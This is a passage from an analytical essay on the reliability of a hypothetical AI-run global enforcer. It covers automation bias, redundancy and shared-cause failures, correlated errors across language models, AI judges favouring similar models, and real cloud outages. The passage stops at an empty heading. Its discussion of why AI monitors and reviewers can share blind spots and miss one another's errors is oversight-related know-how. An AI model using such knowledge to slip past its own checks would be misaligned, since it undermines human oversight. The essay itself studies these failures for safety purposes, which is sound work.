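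Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army, warns against blaming the Patriot crews. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it saw, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and the Army did not teach operators about it. *Machine Failing* goes further and argues that the way the Army bought and developed the software explains more than Perrow's theory does. It says the ghost tracks fit the theory fairly well, whereas the error that killed the Tornado's crew was known and preventable. It also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, given how little time and information they had. So in the Tornado case, tight coupling left the Patriot crew almost no chance to catch the fault, though it did not create the fault.

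### Recent studies of human review

Experiments suggest that automation bias is common even outside emergencies such as a missile attack. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

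Repetition makes people less likely to catch a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the requests the company's programming agent makes for permission to run a command. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, the company replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check, and the participants were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people do exercise judgment when they see a whole proposal instead of one more small request.

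A half-hour review of a suspected plotter is more like reading a plan than clicking through a request. Reviewers would still tend to dismiss alarms out of habit, because almost all of them would be false. Suppose that the 8,000 or so people whom Bostrom thinks deterrence could not stop each make one attempt a year. The reviewers would then see about 22 real plots and 8,000 false alarms a day, and each reviewer would meet a real plot about every 23 shifts. A person who is right to dismiss nearly every alarm may come to dismiss them all, and so miss real plots. If engineers improved the classifier until nearly every alarm was real, reviewers would get used to approving enforcement and would let wrongful cases through.

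Some of the evidence is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. They then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and let the cadets change their answers. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Training may explain these differences, but the study cannot prove it, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with (77 percent correct in practice rounds, against 52 percent). However, earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more such errors when a system is consistently very accurate, so the people reviewing an accurate enforcement system would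 tend to be worse at catching its mistakes.

Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More skepticism of the machine would not have helped that crew. Reviewers need enough time and some information from outside the system they are checking.

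### Enforcement that can wait

Much of the work of preventing catastrophes can be slow. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, licenses for amateur biologists, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that not everybody can own a machine for making it. An agency that tracks AI chips can ask a data center to explain a missing shipment and wait weeks for an answer. Such controls are loosely coupled in many ways. An official can delay or withdraw a decision, and a laboratory that wrongly loses its license can appeal and perhaps use another laboratory's equipment in the meantime.

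These measures also slow the attacker down, as stronger glass in the window does in Schwartau's example. If a plotter must get a license, find a supplier and pass a background check before obtaining a dangerous piece of DNA, the attack takes longer and the sensors have more chances to detect it. The faster measures may then be needed less often.

A government can prevent some harms without stopping every offender. Bostrom points out that greenhouse gases take a long time to build up to dangerous levels, so a government can punish polluters afterward and tolerate a few who escape.

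Even slow enforcement can run out of time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to make sure countries do not turn it into weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares how quickly the agency aims to notice a diversion with its estimates of how long a country would need to make the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume the country has secretly prepared everything else.

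- For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already in metal form, the parts take 7 to 10 days. The goal was to detect a diversion within a month.
- For the same materials in spent reactor fuel, the parts take one to three months, and the goal was three months.
- For low-enriched uranium, they take 3 to 12 months, and the goal was a year.

In the metal case, detection alone could take three times as long as the attack time. Cochran adds that even a week or a month is too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must write a report for its governing board, which must then report to the UN Security Council. Here the time condition fails because the inspections and the institutions are slow. Inspecting more often, or keeping the most dangerous material out of a country, would help without automating the decision.

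Late detection also leaves less time to correct a mistake. If inspectors discover a year-long project in its last week, they have only a week to respond, and an enforcer that normally works slowly might have to rush the cases it nearly missed. Early detection is therefore very valuable, even when the enforcer does not need to intervene immediately.

The threats that force tight coupling give only a short visible warning during preparation, use ingredients that are available everywhere, and would do so much damage that a single success is intolerable. Bostrom's imaginary bomb fits all three criteria, and a sudden software attack that permanently wrecked power grids might come close. Weapons made from guarded nuclear material, viruses that require specially ordered DNA, and AI training runs that need a large data center for months do not force tight coupling, provided that somebody watches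 the material, the suppliers or the data centers closely enough to notice preparations early.

The case for a worldwide enforcer is strongest for threats like Bostrom's bomb, where slower measures would not work, but those threats would also leave the enforcer the least time to correct its own mistakes. It could also act too hastily on slower threats. If the same AI decided on bombs and DNA orders under the same rules, it might lock a laboratory within minutes when it had 57 days to ask questions, unless its designers had built in a delay.

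## Why backups and copies can fail together

If an enforcement system has no time to correct a mistake, it has to avoid making one. Engineers usually try to do this with redundancy, giving the same job to more than one part so that one can fail without harm.

### The case for redundancy

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern form of the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave, so that the group could be more reliable than any single machine.

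Redundancy also lets engineers claim a level of safety they could never test. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about once in 114,000 years. Nobody can run a part for that long. But if two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

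An enforcement system might gain even more from redundancy. Suppose each classifying AI misses 1 percent of plots and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent orders, and that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. If either of two classifiers can raise the alarm, the system misses only 0.01 percent of plots but flags almost 2 percent of innocent orders. If both must agree, it flags only 0.01 percent of innocent orders but misses almost 2 percent of plots. With three classifiers and a majority vote, both error rates fall to about 0.03 percent. Voting therefore seems to avoid the usual trade-off between lapses and wrongful enforcement, provided the mistakes are independent.

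### A safety device that blocked a reactor's coolant

Perrow accepts that backups are the main defense in a nuclear plant, but thinks they are also a major source of failure, because every added part can interact with the others. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed the growing complexity of designs for several parts failing at once. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent these failures, and Hagen complained that every proposed fix added more components.

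A backup also needs something to decide when to use it. On an airliner, an electronic supervisor detects that an engine has failed, cuts its fuel and adjusts the rudder. The supervisor can fail too. Engineers could give it a backup, but then they would need another supervisor to choose between the two. Downer says they eventually have to rely on a single part working without a backup.

The best-known case of a safety feature causing an accident is the partial meltdown of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966. Liquid sodium entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and cooled the core as it flowed up through it. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design somebody worried that if the core melted, the fuel might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers added six metal guides to spread out any molten fuel, and covered them with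 thin sheets of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

Two of the sheets came loose. The sodium carried them up against the bottom of the core, where they blocked 97 percent of the flow to two bundles of fuel (Touran 2022). In June the sodium leaving one part of the core had been 20 to 25 percent hotter than elsewhere, and by August the difference was more than 40 percent. Workers suspected faulty thermometers and moved some of the fuel to check. They restarted the reactor in October. Radiation alarms went off the next day, and the operators shut it down. The two bundles had partly melted. The NRC's *Fermi* page reports no abnormal release of radioactivity and says the reactor restarted three years and nine months later. By then workers had removed the guides because they had decided the guides served no useful safety purpose.

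The case of the zirconium sheets is about added safety devices in general rather than backups in the strict sense, because the sheets didn't duplicate anything. It may not have been a system accident either, since Lochbaum thinks a reviewer could have prevented it by asking what would happen if a sheet broke loose.

An enforcement system could have a similar problem. To guard against wrongful enforcement, its designers might add a monitor that grounds every drone when the deciding AI behaves unusually. An attack with a completely new weapon would probably make the AI behave unusually, so the monitor would ground the drones just when the system needed them.

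In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson find Perrow's argument about redundancy compelling. They object that he treats redundancy as engineers' only tool, when engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design.

### Why more guards may mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. Each added guard, for instance, raises the chance that one of them is working with terrorists.

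Sagan compares this to adding engines to an aircraft. An extra engine can keep the plane in the air if the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. Downer illustrates this with a hypothetical plane that has very unreliable engines but can fly on one. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is then 10 percent with one engine, 2.8 percent with two, 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used the same reasoning, with much smaller probabilities, when it gave its 777 two engines. Likewise, if several AIs could each order an intervention without the others, adding another would make a lapse in enforcement less likely but an attack on the wrong target more likely.

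People may also check less carefully when they know about a backup, because they expect somebody else to find the mistake. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) describes how NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though one crash cannot prove it. Sagan points out that machine parts are usually unaware of one another. But an AI reviewer that knew another AI would check its work might be less careful, as a person might.

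A backup can also encourage people to take more risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber rings, the second designed to seal the joint if hot gas got past the first. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers warned that the cold might keep the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold made both rings less resilient, and the shuttle exploded.

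The official commission's explanation of the decision emphasized pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and culture had gradually made known dangers seem acceptable. But the managers' own accounts suggest that the second ring reassured them. Governments might similarly expect a worldwide enforcer to catch anything that went wrong, and so permit riskier biological research or cut back their own inspections.

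Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend heavily on invented numbers. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed the rule so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current value, and the force quickly became almost perfect as it grew. He also noted that a traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five, and that a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. No public data showed which rule was right, but mock attacks could provide some.

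*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force using Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but greater risk-taking did not have the same effect. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's assumptions, it cannot show how real guards behave, but it suggests that shared failures are the most important of his objections to adding guards.

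### Counting shared causes

In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into a cloud of volcanic ash. The aviation industry had considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted at a lower altitude and the plane landed safely, but the extra engines had given no protection against the ash because it stopped all of them.

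Parts maintained by the same people can also fail together. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner whose three engines had trouble on the same flight because the same mechanics had left the same seals off each one. A backup can also have the same design flaw as the main system. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and disintegrated. Its guidance software had produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and failed for the same reason at almost the same moment.

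Engineers can allow for such causes with the beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry began to use in the 1970s. Suppose a system has several channels, each able to do the whole job, and each fails with chance *p*. The model assumes that a fraction *β* of these failures have a shared cause that disables every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. The chance that two channels both fail is then approximately

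*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

For three channels the exponent is 3 instead of 2. The table gives the chance that every channel fails if *p* is 0.001.

| Channels | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If each channel fails once in a thousand uses and a tenth of those failures are shared, a second channel makes the system about ten times safer instead of a thousand times. A third reduces the remaining risk by less than 1 percent. Adding more channels cannot reduce the risk below *βp*, the shared fraction times the failure rate of one channel, which here is 1 in 10,000. If two classifiers with this failure rate screened a million DNA orders a day, both would misjudge the same order about once a day if their errors were independent,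 but about 100 times a day if a tenth of the errors were shared.

The model is crude because a real shared cause might disable only two channels out of three, in which case the third would help more than the table suggests. *β* is also hard to estimate. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979) reported that engineers in general had difficulty assessing how much shared failures reduced the reliability of backups. The more reliable the parts, the longer engineers would have to test them together to see even one joint failure.

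An enforcement system also faces plotters who would search for its weak points. The classifiers might share only 10 percent of their ordinary errors, but a plotter who could test disguises on copies of the classifiers would deliberately choose one that fools them all.

### Programs that different people wrote

An obvious remedy is to make the channels different. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing this with software by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote on their outputs. This would have prevented the Ariane disaster if the other teams had not made the same mistake.

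In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a simple anti-missile program that would read radar reflections, decide whether an object was a threat, and, if so, give the signal to launch an interceptor. The students received the same written requirements but were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

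The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

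These were small programs by students, most of whom had only a few months of work experience. Supporters of the method also criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. They concluded only that engineers must allow for shared errors when they calculate the benefit of writing several versions, not that the method was useless. Downer summarizes later experiments in much the same way, saying that different designs are safer than identical copies but less safe than truly independent ones would be.

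Cost was always a major obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write. But if AI models write all the versions, or if the classifiers in an enforcement system are themselves AI models, the benefit of having several depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

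### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies may still share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

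Random guessing is a low standard, because people and AI models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

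Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent received none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, but for the rest, applying to another firm helped less than they might have expected. Similarly, if one classifier wrongly flagged a laboratory, a second classifier might make the same mistake on appeal.

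For an enforcement system, it matters less whether two models give the same wrong answer than whether they are wrong about the same cases. If the only choices are "harmless" and "dangerous", two classifiers that are both wrong must agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer to this. In its simplest form it is

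*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Here the expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two classifiers are each right 90 percent of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of cases and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agreed on 91 percent, their similarity would be 0.5, and both would be wrong on 5.5 percent of cases.

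Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend, which was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

Similar models also overrate one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In one example, a large Alibaba model marked a smaller Alibaba model's answers correct more often than a Meta model's, although the Meta model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Alibaba model 41 percent. An AI reviewer that resembles the classifier it checks may therefore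 approve the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The questions may also exaggerate the trend, because when an answer key is wrong, two strong models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. The studies show that stronger models' errors tended to be more alike, but they cannot show how alike the errors of newer models are, or how often two enforcement classifiers would be wrong together.

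Stronger models can make more similar errors than weaker ones and still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose a weaker classifier fails once in 100 cases and shares a tenth of its failures with a second model. By the beta-factor formula, both fail about once in 900 cases. A stronger classifier might fail once in 1,000 cases and share 40 percent of its failures, so both would fail about once in 2,500. The stronger pair is safer, but adding the second model reduces failures only 2.5-fold, compared with about ninefold for the weaker pair. Designers who wanted more from a second check could have it use different information, as a ship's navigator checks a satellite position against landmarks. An inspector who visits a laboratory could find out things that no number of classifiers would learn from the order log.

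### Copies that could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the strongest argument that an AI-run institution could escape these problems. (Shulman is the researcher who imagined AI police enforcing weapons bans for billions of years.) The paper argues that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, it will become feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. It claims that this is possible, not that it is likely or desirable, and it assumes that people will eventually learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend.

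The argument begins with digital error correction, in which a computer stores several copies of its data, compares them regularly, and restores any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one in a million chance of changing between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a trillion, and a majority of five about once in 100 quadrillion. These figures assume that copies fail independently, which is reasonable here because a random fault in a computer in Chile has nothing to do with one in Norway. If the institution also scattered copies of its goals around the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could survive such a catastrophe and prevent such an attack.

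A written goal also needs interpretation, since the people who write it cannot foresee every case. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains, that could judge new situations as the founders would have wanted. They admit that an AI has to keep learning about the world, and that learning might change its values if it stores them the way humans seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions.

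Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent the AIs' values from drifting. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no chance to drift. It could also start several copies, inform them in different ways, and have them discuss the answer. It could regularly reset AIs that do routine work, and have other AIs supervise those that would lose necessary knowledge if reset. If many AIs with slightly different backgrounds voted, random changes in their values would cancel out. Given these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to eliminate.

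Error correction is a good answer to the worry that an enforcer would slowly forget or distort its purpose, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original. In the hypothetical epidemic described earlier, a million perfect copies of the enforcer would all have locked the hospital laboratories, because each would have had the rule that treated silence as concealment. Starting a fresh copy would not have helped, because the original had the rule too. Resetting an AI could make matters worse by erasing what it had learned from an earlier false alarm, unless engineers had added the lesson to the version they restored.

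Copies of an AI also share any blind spot that comes from training. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a majority vote removes drift that is "effectively random". If every copy misjudges a certain kind of DNA order because the original never saw one like it, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Giving the copies different information might expose the problem, since one might learn something that made it disagree. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

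Finnveden and colleagues expect some systematic faults to be found. Their checks might reveal situations in which the AIs reliably behave badly, or in which it is unclear how they should behave. They think engineers could usually find the reason and change the design. If the engineers couldn't, a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such situations and settle the matter in a way that was worse but not catastrophic. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress so that no situation arose that its original values could not clearly judge.

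An enforcer has less freedom to do this than most institutions, because the people it watches choose many of the situations it faces. It could refuse to reason about a confusing philosophical question, but it would have to decide whether an unfamiliar DNA order was for a weapon. Letting the order through would risk a lapse in enforcement, and blocking every unfamiliar order would stop much legitimate research. It could keep new cases from arising only by controlling what everyone else was allowed to invent.

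## How one fault spreads worldwide

Copies of an enforcer that share a blind spot are all wrong from the start. A fault can also begin in one place and travel. The simplest model of such a cascade uses a single number, *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes *R* others, which cause *R*² more, and so on, so the expected total is

*1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)*

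as long as *R* is below 1. The total is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the failure can reach the whole system, although a particular cascade may still die out early by luck.

When *R* is near 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the expected damage. Engineers who add a few connections and raise *R* from 0.98 to 0.99 double that damage. They may also get little warning from experience. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent chance events usually do, then at *R* = 0.99 about half of all initial failures lead to at most one more. The average of 100 failures per initial fault comes from a few very large cascades, so an operator could see a dozen faults without seeing a large cascade.

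The model assumes that every failure is equally likely to cause others, that *R* stays the same throughout, and that the supply of working parts never runs low. In an enforcement system, *R* would probably depend on how busy the system was. If a data center that classified DNA orders failed on a quiet day, others could take over its work. During an epidemic, the extra work might overload a second data center, and then a third.

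### Networks that depend on each other

An enforcement system would also depend on other systems, which might depend on it. Its sensors and classifiers need electricity, and the computers that control a power grid need network connections that the enforcer could cut. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other. In the model, a failure in the first network disables parts of the second, which disables more of the first, and so on until the damage stops spreading.

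Their simplest case uses random networks, in which each part has *k* links on average. A part works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster. In a single network, the fraction *x* of parts in that cluster satisfies *x* = 1 − *e*^(−*kx*), where *e*^(−*kx*) is the chance that a part has no link to the cluster. When two networks depend on each other, a part needs a connection in both, so the equation becomes *x* = (1 − *e*^(−*kx*))². Solving the two equations gives the share of parts that still work:

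| Average links per part | One network alone | Two networks that depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| 2.4 | 88% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as it loses links and falls apart only when the average number of links per part drops to 1, whereas the pair collapses all at once at about 2.45. An operator who watched the share of working parts decline to 62 percent might expect the next loss to be small, but it would take down all the remaining parts.

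Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, make two networks that depend on each other more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a barely connected part of the other, so it can fail when that part does.

These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains, each part depends on exactly one part of the other network, the first failures are random, and the exact results hold for networks of unlimited size. The model also assumes that a part stops immediately when it loses its partner, whereas a real data center has batteries and a power station can often run for a while without instructions. The model shows that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, but it doesn't give the point at which any actual system would collapse.

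Connections between networks can also limit cascades. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models networks whose parts pass their load to neighboring parts when they overflow. A few links to another network reduce the largest cascades, because the other network can absorb the excess. Too many links make the largest cascades more frequent, partly because the other network's overflow arrives more easily. Each network therefore does best with an intermediate number of links.

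That amount of linking is best for a single network. Each new link adds load as well as capacity, so the whole collection of networks suffers larger cascades, and a worldwide enforcer depends on the whole collection. A regional manager who sensibly linked a data center to its neighbors could make a local failure less likely but a global one worse. Brummitt and colleagues derived this result using approximations and simulations of artificial networks that roughly resemble linked power grids, so it warns of a possible mechanism but doesn't measure the risk in a real system.

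A similar failure occurred at a Google data center in London in October 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), an underground cable fault cut the only power line then supplying the building. A second line was disconnected for repairs, but the controllers detected voltage on it, registered the building as powered, and did not start the generators. The standby controller ran the same program as the active one and failed in the same way. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out within minutes.

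Customers' work then moved automatically to two neighboring zones that still had power. Their spare capacity kept some services running, and one service rerouted its new batch jobs within about a minute and lost no data. But the sudden demand filled that capacity, and the same connections that allowed the rerouting also spread errors to some customers who had never used the failed zone. The disruption lasted just over six hours.

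### Security software that failed everywhere

No existing system polices the world, but some companies send frequent updates to protective software on machines in almost every country. Their update channels are the nearest counterparts to the enforcement system's. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, warn that shared software, common AI models and synchronized automation can spread a failure by routes that a map of physical connections does not show. For example, a hospital in Ohio and an airport in Berlin may have no connection except that they run the same security program.

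On July 19, 2024, an update from CrowdStrike, the security company behind the 1-10-60 rule, crashed computers around the world. Its program runs deep inside Windows and starts early to catch malicious software that also starts early. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when the company introduced a new kind of detection rule with 21 fields. The code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never read the missing value. The July update included a rule that required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read a value that did not exist.

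Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected more than 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing as they started and could not download the fix, so people had to repair them by hand. Getting about 99 percent of the machines back online took ten days.

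CrowdStrike had tested the new kind of rule, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that checked each update before release was written on the wrong assumption that the machines would supply 21 values. Several earlier updates had worked. Sending the July update to a small group of machines first would probably have revealed the problem, but the company did not do so.

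Google's failure on June 12, 2025, involved software closer to an enforcer, since its job is to apply rules. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's limits. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, the failure originated in a new feature for checking those limits, added on May 29. Google introduced the code one region at a time as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout.

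Two weeks later, a policy arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed, restarted, read the blank fields and crashed again. BTW Media reports that the outage affected more than 50 cloud services. Its *One policy every region* adds that computing resources customers were already using were not directly affected, because Service Control decides on new requests.

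Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes of the start, they had turned off that part of the code everywhere, using a "red button" they had built for this purpose. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they shared, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google couldn't post a public notice for about an hour because its status page had failed too. Some customers also lost the monitoring tools they would have used to detect the failure.

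The third failure produced something like mass wrongful enforcement. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted bots with an AI model that scores how likely each visitor is to be human. The model uses a file that lists the traits to consider, and Cloudflare sends a new copy to its whole network every five minutes. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that produced the file to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded a limit of 200 traits. Cloudflare's newer software crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages.

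The older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked many real people. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reports that the outage as a whole disrupted thousands of websites and services, including X.

Errors began about 15 minutes after the change, but finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so at first some of the files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because their status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. More than three hours after the change, they stopped making new files and inserted an old one by hand. Most traffic soon returned to normal, but a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded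 the control panel. The last services recovered at 17:06, six hours after the change.

### Cautious with code, quick with data

All three companies had taken precautions with the software itself. CrowdStrike tested each new version extensively, Google introduced its code region by region, and Cloudflare was changing its database in stages. But in each case the fault spread worldwide as data, in a rule, a policy or a list, through a channel built to be fast. Google's slow rollout did not help because the data that would trigger the fault was missing. A designer planning to release an enforcer's updates in stages would have to stage such data too, and test it in conditions that exercise the code.

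Cloudflare says its file must go out often and quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. CrowdStrike sends rules separately from its software so that it can respond to new threats without waiting for a new version. An enforcer would have even more reason to act fast when sending out, for example, a description of a new way to make a virus. Sending the description to one region first would protect the others if it contained an error, but would leave them exposed to the virus in the meantime.

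In each of these failures, a central source gave every machine the same bad data, which makes them common-cause failures. The formula for a cascade assumes that a fault passes from machine to machine, which the original fault did not do here. An average such as *R* can badly understate this danger. Suppose one server sends updates to 8 million machines, and no machine can affect another. A fault in a randomly chosen part of this system brings down about two parts on average, the same as in a cascade where *R* is 0.5. But that average combines 8 million possible faults that each stop one machine with one fault, in the server, that stops them all.

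The failures did cause secondary cascades. Programs overloaded Google's database as they restarted, and TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* lists Spotify and some of Cloudflare's services among those the Google outage disrupted. Five months later, Cloudflare had an outage of its own. A company that used both Google and Cloudflare might have thought of them as separate suppliers, even though the Google outage had disrupted services at both.

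These disasters are also rare relative to the number of updates. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, or more than 100,000 a year, and called this its worst outage since 2019. That failure rate is easier to tolerate in commercial software than in an enforcer. If an enforcer sent updates equally often, one civilization-ending failure every 10,000 years would mean one in about a billion updates. In Thorstad's model, that rate would remove most of the benefit. Most bad updates would do far less damage, so ordinary updates could be allowed to fail more often, but nobody knows how much more often.

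A capable AI could probably have prevented some of these faults. In CrowdStrike's case, one piece of code supplied 20 inputs and another expected 21, which an AI reviewer comparing the two might have noticed in seconds. Cloudflare's fault would have been harder to prevent, because the engineer who changed the permissions had to realize that a query in another part of the company relied on the old ones.

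### The outages of November 2026

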